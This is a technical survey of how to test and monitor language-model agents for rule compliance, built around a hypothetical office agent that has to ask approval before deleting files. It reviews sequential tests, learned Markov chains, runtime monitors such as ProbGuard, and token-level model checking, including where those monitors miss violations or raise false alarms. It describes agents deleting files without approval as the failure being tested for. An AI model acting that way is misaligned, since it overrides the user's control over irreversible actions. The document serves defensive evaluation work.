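| Tool | What it simulates | What a tester would have to write |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM's simulator | A model in PRISM's own language | A Markov chain that imitates the agent |
| UPPAAL SMC | Timed automata, which are state machines with clocks | An automaton that imitates the agent, or a C library that calls it |
| Plasma Lab | Whatever its simulator plug-in runs | A plug-in that runs the agent |
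| MultiVeStA | Any program that offers the three operations | The code above |

MultiVeStA and Plasma Lab are therefore the natural choices for driving a real agent. UPPAAL can call C libraries only through an extension, which requires all relevant state to pass through the interface, so a library that runs an agent could not store the conversation internally between calls.

By default, PRISM uses the SPRT for threshold properties such as P≥0.95[...] and a confidence interval when the tester asks for the probability itself. Its SPRT has one setting for both error rates, so a tester cannot combine a false fail rate of 5% with a false pass rate of 1%. It also puts the threshold in the middle of the indifference region, so a tester who wants 95% as a strict minimum and 98% as the acceptable level would enter a threshold of 0.965 and a half-width of 0.015. The simulator does not accept nested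 temporal operators, which excludes G(*delete* → F *report*). It also reports an error if any run is still undecided at the length limit.

In UPPAAL SMC, every query sets a limit on time, a clock or the number of steps, so the software can always decide whether an event happened within the limit. UPPAAL's charts leave out runs that do not satisfy the property, according to its *Semantics of the Statistical Queries*. For example, a chart of how long the agent takes to ask would omit the runs in which it never asks.

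### A language model in a simulated population

In July 2026, Blando and colleagues applied MultiVeStA to a simulation that contained a language model. They started from Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which members of two groups live on a grid. Their grid had 20 by 20 cells, about 320 of them occupied. A member is "happy" if at least 70% of its neighbours belong to its own group. Otherwise, it moves to a random empty cell.

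In the modified version, one member used a language model to classify its neighbours. The model was told that it liked either blue or red. For each neighbour, the model read a sentence, "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and called one of two tools to count that neighbour as similar or different. Blando and colleagues first tried four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on short examples. The two smallest chose wrong tools, made too few calls or got stuck. The versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters made no mistakes, and the 4-billion version was faster.

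MultiVeStA estimated the average share of happy members at each step from 1 to 60, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 10 percentage points. It needed 20 simulations for each version. In both, the share rose from about 65% to nearly 100%, with no statistically significant difference between them. The run time, however, was about 2 seconds for one version and 8,917 seconds, or almost two and a half hours, for the other, which made 1,220 calls to the language model at about 7.3 seconds each.

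Few simulations were needed because each one averages over hundreds of members. If 320 members were each happy independently with probability 0.65, the share of happy members would have a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between simulations. But each run of the office agent yields a single 0 or 1. At a compliance rate of 95%, the standard deviation between runs is about 22 percentage points, so an interval of the same width requires about 73 runs.

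The comparison was also insensitive to mistakes by the language model. One member among 320 makes up only 0.3 percentage points of the share, so a model that misclassified every neighbour could have gone unnoticed unless its moves disturbed many other members. Testing the model itself would require measuring something that depends on that one member, such as whether it ever miscounts. The experiment also used no temporal formula or pass threshold.

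### AgentAssay and its 78% reduction

Bhardwaj designed AgentAssay, an open-source Python package from March 2026, specifically for language-model agents. It looks for regressions, meaning changes to a prompt, tool or model that make an agent worse. A developer writes a test function and sets a threshold. The software then runs the agent repeatedly and reports "pass", "fail" or "inconclusive".

In the basic version, the verdict depends on a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive result. If the threshold is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, the lower end of the interval is about 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it is just above 85%, and the agent passes. An inconclusive result sends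 the release to a person for review instead of blocking it.

AgentAssay also offers the SPRT, which uses the threshold as the acceptable level and sets the unacceptable level a chosen distance below it. In Bhardwaj's example, the levels are 0.90 and 0.80, with a false fail rate of 5% and a false pass rate of 10%. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 54 runs on average at either level, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test needs. Bhardwaj gives averages of 52 and 34. For automatic checks before each release, Bhardwaj recommends a cap of 30 runs. The office agent's test needs at least 56 clean runs for a pass, so under that cap it could only fail or be inconclusive.

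The evaluation covered five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4) and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code). It used 7,605 runs and cost $227. In the main part of the evaluation, the models averaged between 106 and 561 tokens per run, far fewer than a long office conversation would take.

The headline result is a 78% reduction in the number of runs, from a fixed 100 to 22 with the SPRT. Every run succeeded, and each success moved the sum towards the pass limit by the same amount, so every repeat took 22 runs. No agent could pass that test in fewer runs, so 78% is the largest possible reduction for a pass. The reduction would be smaller for an agent that sometimes failed. At 95% confidence, 22 successes in 22 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 87%, so they could not show that the agent meets a 95%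 requirement.

The repeats also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Bhardwaj reports 25 repeats for each of ten pairs of model and scenario. For the fixed-size test alone, these would require 25,000 fresh runs, more than three times as many as in the whole evaluation. Many repeats must therefore have reused the same runs.

### What the behavioural fingerprints detected

A pass or fail reduces a whole run to one bit. AgentAssay can also summarise each run as a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers, which cover matters such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, and whether it recovered from errors. To compare two versions, the software computes Hotelling's statistic,

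T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] · dᵀS⁻¹d,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs, d is the difference between the average fingerprints, and S describes how much the features vary and move together. With a single feature, T² is the square of the familiar t statistic. A large value means that the two averages differ by more than run-to-run variation would explain.

With fingerprints, AgentAssay reported a change in 86% of comparisons (another passage gives 79%), while pass/fail testing reported none. Every model succeeded in every run, so pass/fail testing had no drop in the success rate to detect. Bhardwaj does not describe any deliberate change to the agents and says that experiments with induced regressions are still in preparation. Without a known change, nobody can tell how many of the reported changes were real and how many were false alarms. A better experiment would first compare two batches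 of runs from the same version, where a test at the 5% level should report a change about 5% of the time. It would then compare that version with one whose prompt lacks an instruction.

Even a reliable fingerprint could not replace the approval rule. The office agent's fingerprint would change if the agent began to write longer reports, which is harmless, but it might not change if the agent began to delete before asking for approval, because the same actions would still occur in the same proportions.

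### Recorded runs and the order of events

AgentAssay's full configuration analysed recorded runs instead of making new ones, for a reported saving of 100%. This is sound when the requirement changes but the agent does not. If the tester replaces ¬*irr* W *ask* with the stricter rule for each file, a monitor can check old traces against the new formula with very little computation, provided that those traces contain the necessary events.

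When the agent changes, the old traces come from a different distribution and contain none of the new version's choices. Replaying the recorded user's messages to the new version helps little, because those messages answer what the old version wrote. For this reason, Bhardwaj's theorem about recorded runs makes an exception for comparisons between versions. Old runs can still serve as the baseline, so only the new version needs fresh runs.

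Most of AgentAssay's checks ignore the order of events. By definition, its pass/fail judgement depends only on the request and the final output, so runs A and B from the first section would get the same verdict. One measure that does use order is decision-path coverage, which estimates how many of the agent's possible sequences of actions the tests have included. It borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. If the tests have produced d different sequences, f₁ of them once and f₂ of them twice, the estimated total is

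d + f₁² / (2f₂).

If the tests produce 40 distinct sequences, of which 20 occurred once and 10 twice, the estimated total is 40 + 400/20 = 60, so the tests have covered about two-thirds of it. The office agent's tester can use this to judge how varied the runs were, but not to identify which sequences are violations.

A tester could add the missing rule by passing the trace to a monitor for ¬*irr* W *ask* inside the test function, since AgentAssay's code returns a complete trace from each run. Each run starts from a single text, so the program that AgentAssay calls has to include the simulated user. This setup would combine a temporal formula, sampled conversations and a sequential test. C³LLM and AgentLTL, covered earlier, check temporal properties of sampled runs, but neither uses a sequential test.

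Bhardwaj proposes damaging an agent on purpose to check whether the tests detect it. The 12 kinds of damage include dropping an instruction from the prompt and cutting the context short. The office agent's tester could remove "confirm before deleting" and repeat the test. If the damaged agent still passes, either the instruction made little difference or the population contains too few requests that call for a deletion.

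### Testing the steps within one run

The SPRT treats a whole run as one observation. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply a sequential test to the steps of a single run, to stop it early if it is likely to end in a wrong answer. After each step, a second model called a verifier scores the run so far. The test then computes

M = (probability of these scores in unsuccessful runs) / (probability of these scores in successful runs).

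If M were exact, Ville's inequality would again apply: flagging a run when M reaches 1/α would flag at most a share α of successful runs, no matter how many steps they had. In practice, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate M from earlier runs with known outcomes. At each step, a simple statistical model uses the scores so far to estimate the probability g of success. With π as the overall share of successful runs, Bayes' rule gives

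M ≈ [(1 − g)/g] · [π/(1 − π)].

Since this is only an estimate, 1/α is no longer a safe limit. They therefore take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest M in each, and set the limit so that few of these values exceed it. With their settings, limiting false alarms to 5% requires at least 116 successful runs in this second set.

Flagging every run whose estimated chance of success falls below a fixed value does not control false alarms, even when the estimates are accurate. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which 99% of runs have a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% have a 50% chance. Out of 100,000 runs, 495 successes come from the first group and 500 from the second. Flagging every run with a chance below 1% therefore stops about half of the successful runs.

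They tested the method on six question sets covering mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, using three agents based on older models. The results below are for HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, with an allowed false alarm rate of 40%.

| Method | Unsuccessful runs flagged | Successful runs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Verifier's scores alone | 84% | 60% |
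| Verifier's scores with a calibrated limit | 36% | 12% |

E-valuator was the only one of the three to catch most unsuccessful runs within the allowed rate, but it also stopped 31% of good runs, which would be too many for most products. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early cut token use by 16% but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have saved about as much and left accuracy at about 48%. In the best result on any of the sets, early stopping kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

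For the office agent, the tester could replace "wrong answer" with "violates the approval rule" and try to stop a run before the deletion. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest early detection of harmful runs as future work. If 2% of runs violate the rule, 300 earlier runs contain about six violations, which gives the tester very few examples for learning what a run looks like before a violation. The guarantee also covers false alarms but not missed violations, unless the tester swaps the two hypotheses. If the product stops suspicious runs, the agent and its alarm together form a new system whose compliance rate must be tested separately.

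### Retesting after a change

A verdict applies to one version of the agent. A developer whose agent fails will usually change the prompt and test again, which carries the same risk as repeating a test on one version. With 20 unacceptable versions and a false pass rate of 5%, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned attempts. With 20 attempts, each gets a false pass rate of 0.25%. A version without violations then needs 111 runs to pass instead of 56, and a version at 95% needs about 329 on average instead of 159. Developers rarely know the number of attempts in advance, but they can give attempt number k a false pass rate of

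0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

These rates add up to 5% however many attempts follow. The first attempt then needs 69 runs without a failure and the twentieth needs 168, so the required number of runs grows slowly. Every attempt needs new runs. It also needs new tasks if the developer has studied the failures, because a prompt written to fix particular requests may not help with others.

AgentAssay includes a shortcut called a warm start, in which the sum for a new version starts at a value based on earlier results instead of at zero. Suppose the office agent's previous version had 37 clean runs, so the new version starts at −2. It can then pass after 19 clean runs, but if the update has lowered its compliance to 90%, it will pass about 37% of the time instead of 5%, or about seven times as often. Bhardwaj derives the same factor as a worst case and requires the two versions to have similar success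 rates, but testers usually run the test to find out whether they do.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss a gradual decline. AgentAssay's regression check reports a failure only if the observed drop is statistically significant and exceeds a minimum size (10 percentage points in Bhardwaj's examples). Five updates that each lower the office agent's compliance by four points could all pass, even though together they would reduce it from 97% to 77%. Testing every version against the same 95% requirement avoids this problem.

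Large drops in compliance show up quickly in testing. Bhardwaj describes an imagined support agent whose accuracy falls from 93% to 71% when the provider silently updates the model. If the office agent's compliance fell to 71%, the test with levels of 0.95 and 0.90 would fail it after about 20 runs on average, costing $40. After every small change, a developer could therefore run a short test that can fail the agent but not pass it, and save the full test for versions ready for release.

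## Checking a Markov chain built from the agent

All the tests so far run the agent and count the results. A tester can instead build a finite Markov chain that imitates the agent and have software compute the probability that the chain satisfies the formula. The tester can estimate the chain from recorded runs, which show how often the agent moves from one kind of situation to another. This chain is small but leaves out most of the history. The tester can also build a chain from the language model's token probabilities. This chain keeps the whole history, but it grows so fast that the tools described below stop after a few dozen tokens.

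### A five-state chain by hand

Suppose a tester has 200 complete recorded runs of the office agent and assigns each step to one of five states:

- *searching*: the agent has not yet located the files that the user wants to remove
- *ready*: the agent has located them
- *asked*: the agent has asked for approval
- *violated*: the agent has done something irreversible without asking
- *finished*: the conversation has ended without a request or an irreversible action.

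Every run starts in *searching*. Nothing that happens after *asked*, *violated* or *finished* can change the verdict on ¬*irr* W *ask*, so the tester only needs to count transitions out of the other two states.

| From | to *searching* | to *ready* | to *asked* | to *violated* | to *finished* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *searching* | 150 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 400 |
| *ready* | 50 | 0 | 121 | 9 | 0 | 180 |

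Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. Let s and r be the probabilities of ever reaching *violated* from *searching* and from *ready*. Then

s = 0.375s + 0.45r

r = 0.05 + 0.278s.

The first equation gives s = 0.72r. Substituting this into the second gives r = 0.05 + 0.2r, so r = 0.0625 and s = 0.045. The agent acts before asking in 4.5% of runs, which is within the 5% limit.

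The tester could have found this figure by counting, since 9 of the 200 runs end in *violated*. The two methods always agree when the runs are complete and start in the same state, and the chain's probabilities come from raw counts, because the average visits per run then satisfy the same balance equations as the chain's expected visits. The chain's estimate is therefore no more certain than the count. A 95% interval for 9 violations in 200 runs goes from 2.1% to 8.4%, however precisely the software solves the equations.

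The chain is more useful for other questions. It gives a 6.25% chance of a violation once the agent has located the files, and a 3.7% chance of one within the first four steps. The tester can also use it to predict the effect of a change. Runs visit *ready* 0.9 times on average, and 5% of those visits lead directly to a violation, which gives a violation rate of 4.5% (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045). If a warning in the delete tool cut that 5% to 2% because the agent asked instead, the violation rate would fall to 1.8%. This assumes that the warning changes nothing else, so the tester would still need new runs to confirm the prediction.

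### ProbGuard's warnings

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned chain to warn of violations before they happen. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The tester chooses a few predicates, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each possible combination of true and false values is a state. In the recorded runs, 31 of the 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in kitchen" led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 16.85%.

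Raw counts give a probability of zero to anything that never happened in the recorded runs. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary observation to every transition that the tester considers possible. If nᵢⱼ is the number of transitions from state i to state j, nᵢ is the total out of state i, and kᵢ is the number of possible transitions out of it, the estimate is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ).

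When the violation rate is close to the threshold, the verdict can depend on which unseen transitions the tester allows. For the office agent, smoothing only the six transitions in the table raises the rate from 4.5% to 4.9%. If the tester also allows direct transitions from *searching* to *asked* or *violated*, which no recorded run contains, the rate becomes 5.4% and the agent misses the requirement.

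While the agent works, the monitor identifies the current state and looks up the probability that the rest of the run will be safe. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. In one example the probability is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.9, so the agent receives a message with the rule, the current state and the risky transition. A rule with a deadline needs a countdown in the state. For "report within two steps of each deletion", the countdown would start at a deletion, and the chain would enter a violated state if the countdown ran out before a report.

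Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an older model.

| Response to a warning | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add a warning to the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

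Adding warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. Warnings did better on both measures than stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.5. Stopping at 0.9 almost eliminated unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten.

The second set of tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that does not contain a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead. At 0.5, it raised false alarms on 75% of safe drives. At 0.7, the longest warning increased to 38.66 seconds, but this was of little use because the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

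### Errors in the transition probabilities

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also calculate how many recorded runs would guarantee an accurate chain. The number depends on how much the chain magnifies small errors. For example, if an agent has a 99.9% chance of staying in a state at each step, a 0.01% chance of committing a violation and a 0.09% chance of finishing, the chance of an eventual violation is 0.01 / 0.10 = 10%. If the true chance of a violation at each step is 0.02%, the chance of an eventual violation is 0.02 / 0.11 ≈ 18%, so an error of 0.01 percentage points in one transition changes the result by about 8 points.

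The household chains magnified errors by a factor of 1 to 481. The tester would need 530 to about 100,000 runs per task to be within 10 percentage points of the true probability with 95% confidence. The driving chains stayed in the same state more than 99.9% of the time and had factors of 10 to 100 million, which made this guarantee impractical. Without smoothing, a weaker guarantee that covers only the safety property needs 185 to 1,016 runs.

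Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per task or driving scenario. Their results show that a rough chain can still provide useful warnings, but they don't establish that a figure such as 0.86 is accurate, because a share estimated from 30 runs can easily be off by 15 percentage points.

### When two histories share a state

The guarantee also assumes that the future depends only on the current state. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of states, which no amount of data can correct.

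Suppose each recorded conversation contains ten pending deletions, and each deletion needs its own approval. In 10% of conversations, the software has compressed the text and dropped the approval rule before the first deletion. The agent then skips the request half the time, independently at each deletion. In the other 90% it always asks. If the chain has one *pending* state for both kinds of conversation, along with a count of deletions so far, it gives a 5% chance of an unapproved deletion each time. The predicted share of conversations with at least one is

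1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

but the true share is

0.10 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 10%.

Recording another million conversations would only bring the estimate closer to 40%, because the chain spreads the lapses over all conversations when they are actually concentrated in a tenth of them.

Treating the first violation as final, as in the hand-built chain, corrects the figure for whole conversations, but the warnings would still be wrong. At the first pending deletion, the chain would give every conversation a 10% chance of a later violation. The true chance is almost 100% in conversations without the rule and zero in the others. A monitor that interrupts when the estimated chance of avoiding a violation falls below 0.95 would interrupt every conversation there, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would interrupt none.

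Adding the predicate "the approval rule is in the context window" fixes this example, and the software that compresses the text could log whether it is true. But the tester has to know that the predicate matters. An old note in the agent's memory or an impatient message from the user could cause the same problem.

### AgentGuard and TriCEGAR

ProbGuard uses predicates chosen by domain experts and runs recorded before deployment. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes software that records each transition while the agent works, updates the estimated probabilities and periodically checks the model with Storm, a program similar to PRISM. The developer still defines the states. In the paper's example, a software-repair agent has states such as "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug". After forming a hypothesis, it searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls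 25% of the time. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of its predictions' accuracy.

A model that keeps learning can also be slow to reflect changes in the agent. Suppose 5% of the office agent's first 900 visits to *ready* led directly to a violation, and an update raises the rate to 20%. After 100 more visits, the rate over all 1,000 is only 6.5%. Restarting the counts after each update avoids this but leaves little data at first.

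AgentGuard builds a Markov decision process, in which the agent's choice of tool has no fixed probability. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of model to find the highest possible probability of success and the lowest possible probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. These figures are informative when the main uncertainty is whether a tool will work, but they are a poor fit for the approval rule, which concerns the agent's choices. If the office agent has asked at least once in *ready*, the model includes a strategy that always asks, so the lowest possible violation rate is zero no matter how often the real agent deletes without asking. The tester needs a Markov chain that includes how often the agent makes each choice.

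TriCEGAR's main contribution is to choose the states automatically. It records the agent's variables at each tool call and builds a decision tree of yes-or-no tests, such as "has the agent written any files?" Each end point of the tree is a state. At each branch, the software picks the test that most reduces uncertainty about the next tool call, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of cases in which the next call is a. If the office agent asks in half of the cases and deletes in the other half, H is 1 bit. A test that separates the two perfectly reduces H to zero, so it gains 1 bit.

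This measure favours common differences in behaviour. If the agent deletes without asking in only 5% of cases, H is 0.29 bits. Even a test that predicts every violation then gains at most 0.29 bits, so the software may instead select a test that separates reading from writing. The software also rejects any test whose gain is below a set minimum. A safety tester could avoid this by splitting on whether the run later violates the formula, which Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues mention as an option. Either way, the tree can only use variables the developer chose to record, and the prototype cannot yet apply tests to the meaning of text.

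TriCEGAR is also meant to split a state when model checking produces a suspicious result that no recorded run supports, but that part is not yet implemented. A trial of TriCEGAR used 1,000 normal runs of a simple file-handling agent and 1,000 runs with deliberate anomalies. The software detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual ratio of reads to writes. It also raised many false alarms about the ratio, which suggests that some states still grouped different situations together.

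### Testing whether the chain fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which tests a learned chain before using it. TraceToChain describes each step by features such as the type of tool, whether the call is a retry, and any error code. It groups similar steps into states, adds final states for success and failure, and estimates the transition probabilities with the same kind of smoothing as ProbGuard. Two tests then determine whether to accept the chain.

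The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares how many steps successful runs took with how many the chain predicts. The other test compares the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states. Using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters, the software calculates

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ measure how well the first-order and second-order chains fit the runs (as log-likelihoods), and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of parameters. The first-order chain passes if ΔAIC is positive.

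Both tests accepted all 30 collections of runs simulated from a first-order chain. The timing test also accepted all 15 collections from a second-order chain, but the AIC test rejected all 15. A first-order chain can therefore predict the length of runs well even when the next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one.

The AIC test can still miss a rare dependence. With five intermediate states and two final ones, a full second-order chain has 120 more parameters than a first-order chain, so it is preferred only if its log-likelihood is more than 120 higher. Suppose a state has 180 exits, nine of them to a violation, and the previous step predicts all nine perfectly. The gain is only about 36, so the test would still select the first-order chain, which leaves out the previous step. The test also covers only one extra step of history, so it can miss the effect of an instruction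 that the software dropped 40 steps earlier.

The main evaluation used seven controlled sets of runs, named after agent frameworks such as ReAct and AutoGPT. TraceToChain learned from 200 runs in each set and predicted the share of successes at each step in another 200. Each set's largest error was at most 5.3 percentage points, with a median of 4.8 across the seven sets. An error of 5.3 points is as large as the office agent's whole allowance for violations. Much of it may be due to chance, because a rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points in 200 runs.

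All the runs came from simulated chains, so the first-order assumption was true by construction. The results show that TraceToChain can recover a chain from noisy data when one exists, but not that real agents behave like first-order chains. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves tests on raw runs from SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work, because those tests need consistent features for each step.

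### Unrolling the token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every next token, given the text so far. Starting from a prompt, software can follow each possible token to a new state, then repeat the process from there. Since each state is the complete text so far, no two histories share a state and the Markov assumption holds exactly. The difficulty is the chain's size, since three tokens from a vocabulary of 53 can form about 149,000 sequences, and three from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10¹⁵.

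Practical tools follow only the likely branches and add up the probability of those they discard. Some discarded branches would have satisfied the formula and others would not. In the extreme cases none or all of them would have, so

kept probability ≤ true probability ≤ kept probability + discarded probability,

where "kept" means the probability of the followed branches that satisfy the formula.

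Suppose the office agent is about to write its next message in *ready*. The software follows branches where the agent asks for approval, with a total probability of 0.882, and branches where it deletes at once, with a total of 0.057. The software discards the remaining 0.061. The agent might ask in all or none of the discarded branches, so the probability that it asks is between 0.882 and 0.943. Even the upper bound is below 0.95, so the agent certainly misses a 95% requirement from this starting text. The bounds have no confidence level because nothing was sampled.

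*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool called LLMchecker. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a limit or their number reaches a cap, and sends everything else to a final state. Storm then checks a PCTL formula on the resulting Markov chain. Mistral-7B used male-associated terms within five tokens of "The player won because" with probability 0.0365, and female-associated terms with probability 0.003. Building the chain for this prompt took more than six hours, and checking each formula on its 255,000 to 260,000 states took about seven hours.

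These probabilities are exact only for the restricted text generation that LLMchecker models. In this test, the limit on the probability kept at each step was 80%. If each step kept exactly 80%, five steps would keep 0.8⁵ ≈ 33%, so the unrestricted model could use male-associated terms much more often than 3.65% of the time.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, September 2026) reports the full interval. Its main example is a four-layer model that plans how to manufacture a part, using a vocabulary of 53 tokens. Operations that shape the part must come first, then any that refine it, then any that finish its surface, so the property concerns order, like the approval rule. The software discards tokens with a probability below 0.5% and stops following a path when its total probability falls below 0.01% or it reaches 20 tokens.

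They built 37,554 chains, one for each test input of eight versions of the model. For the version with the most training data, they certified that the average probability of a valid plan was between 0.974 and 1. The versions differed much more than their ordinary accuracy showed. A version trained on 15% of the data got every test answer right when it always chose the most probable token, but only 90.7% of its probability was on valid plans that the software had followed, and the software had discarded the rest.

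In this version, no followed path put the operations in the wrong order. Spieker and colleagues point out that this does not mean the model never would. The average probability of a wrong order could be anywhere from zero to 9.3%, which is the discarded probability. To show that it is below 5%, a tester has to reduce the discarded probability to less than 5%.

Following more branches recovers only some of the discarded probability. After five rounds of expanding the most important discarded branches, the median discarded probability fell from 4.8% to 3.5% for a version of the model trained on 30% of the data. For the version trained on the least data, it fell only from 92.9% to 91.9%, because that model spread its probability over a huge number of unlikely continuations.

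### BEAVER's comparison with sampling

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) chooses which branches to follow more efficiently, by always expanding the most probable unfinished text next. When a text is complete, a checker decides whether it satisfies the requirement. The lower bound is the total probability of the texts that do, and the upper bound adds the probability of every unresolved text. The bounds are valid after every step, so the user can stop at any time. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of expansion resolves every text above a given probability with fewer evaluations of the model.

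They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of an acceptable response was certainly below 90%, and as safe if that probability was certainly at least 90%. For Llama-3.3-70B, 155 of 300 code prompts were risky, 25 were safe, and 120 remained undecided, even though responses had at most 32 tokens. Each code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes.

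BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method, but this factor does not measure its advantage over the sequential test or the confidence intervals described earlier. The sampling method was also designed for certainty. It drew complete responses and added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, so a repeated response gave it no new information. An ordinary statistical test counts repeats as evidence and allows a small risk of error. When the rate is well away from 90%, a few dozen responses are often enough for such a test.

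Sampling can also be combined with unrolling. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, then computed bounds for the answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one of the two reasoning models tested and 49% for the other. A tester of an open-weight office agent could similarly sample conversations up to *ready*, save each one, and compute bounds for the next message.

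### Why whole conversations are out of reach

The calculation needs the probability of every next token. As with importance sampling, customers of a closed model generally can't do it, although the developer could. The result also applies only to the sampling settings used. For example, BEAVER's guarantees cover a temperature of 1, so a product that runs at another temperature needs a new calculation.

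Building the chain quickly becomes slow as the vocabulary grows. Spieker and colleagues also applied their method to an 87-million-parameter model that writes molecular formulas, with a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. The average chain had 13,150 states and took 485 seconds to build, compared with less than a second for the manufacturing model, even though both stopped at 20 tokens.

Length is a bigger problem for an agent, because a single run of the office agent may contain many thousands of tokens. If the software keeps 99.9% of the probability at each token, it has 82% left after 200 tokens but only 14% after 2,000, and the interval is then too wide to verify a 95% requirement.

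Tools and users make the tree even larger. Each branch that calls a tool needs its own copy of the files and accounts, because deleting a folder in one branch must not affect the others. The user's replies have no token probabilities unless an open model plays the user. If the tester leaves the replies unspecified, the chain becomes a Markov decision process in which each possible message is a separate choice.

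Small decision problems avoid most of these difficulties. Spieker and colleagues cite earlier work that extracts Markov chains from decision rules learned by reinforcement learning, and a language model could replace such a rule. Suppose the office agent's software builds each prompt from only four facts: whether the agent has located the files, whether it has asked, whether the user has approved, and whether the files are gone. The tester can record the probability of each permitted action in each of the at most 16 states and supply probabilities for the user's answers and the tools' results. A PCTL checker can then compute the probability of a violation, including for nested formulas that would otherwise need thousands of sampled continuations. The result applies only to an agent whose prompts are built this way, because an agent that sees the whole conversation may act differently in two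 conversations that share the same four facts.

### Choosing between sampling, learning and unrolling

Few researchers have applied probabilistic models to the safety of language-model agents. In their August 2026 survey, Dantas and colleagues found probabilistic grounding in only one of 38 studies. Testers therefore have little evidence about which kind of chain works well on real agents.

Sampling is still the best way to reach a verdict on whole conversations, and it works with closed models. A chain learned from the same complete runs can at best reproduce the observed rate, and smoothing or a poor choice of states can make the result worse.

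A learned chain can help answer questions about the middle of a run, such as when to warn the user, which step contributes most to violations, or which design change to test first. The runs from a sampling test can supply the data, so no new runs are needed. The tester should set some runs aside and use them to check the chain's predictions separately for groups with different histories, such as conversations before and after compression, because the average can be accurate even when the predictions for both groups are far off.

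Unrolling is best when the outcome depends on a short piece of text from an open model, such as the choice between asking and calling the delete tool. It can also be the way to show that a violation is rare with the least computation. If the model assigns a probability of 99.99% to each token of a ten-token request for approval, ten evaluations of the model show that all other responses have a total probability of about 0.1%. Sampling would require 2,995 responses from the same starting text, none with a violation, to show with 95% confidence that violations are no more common than that.
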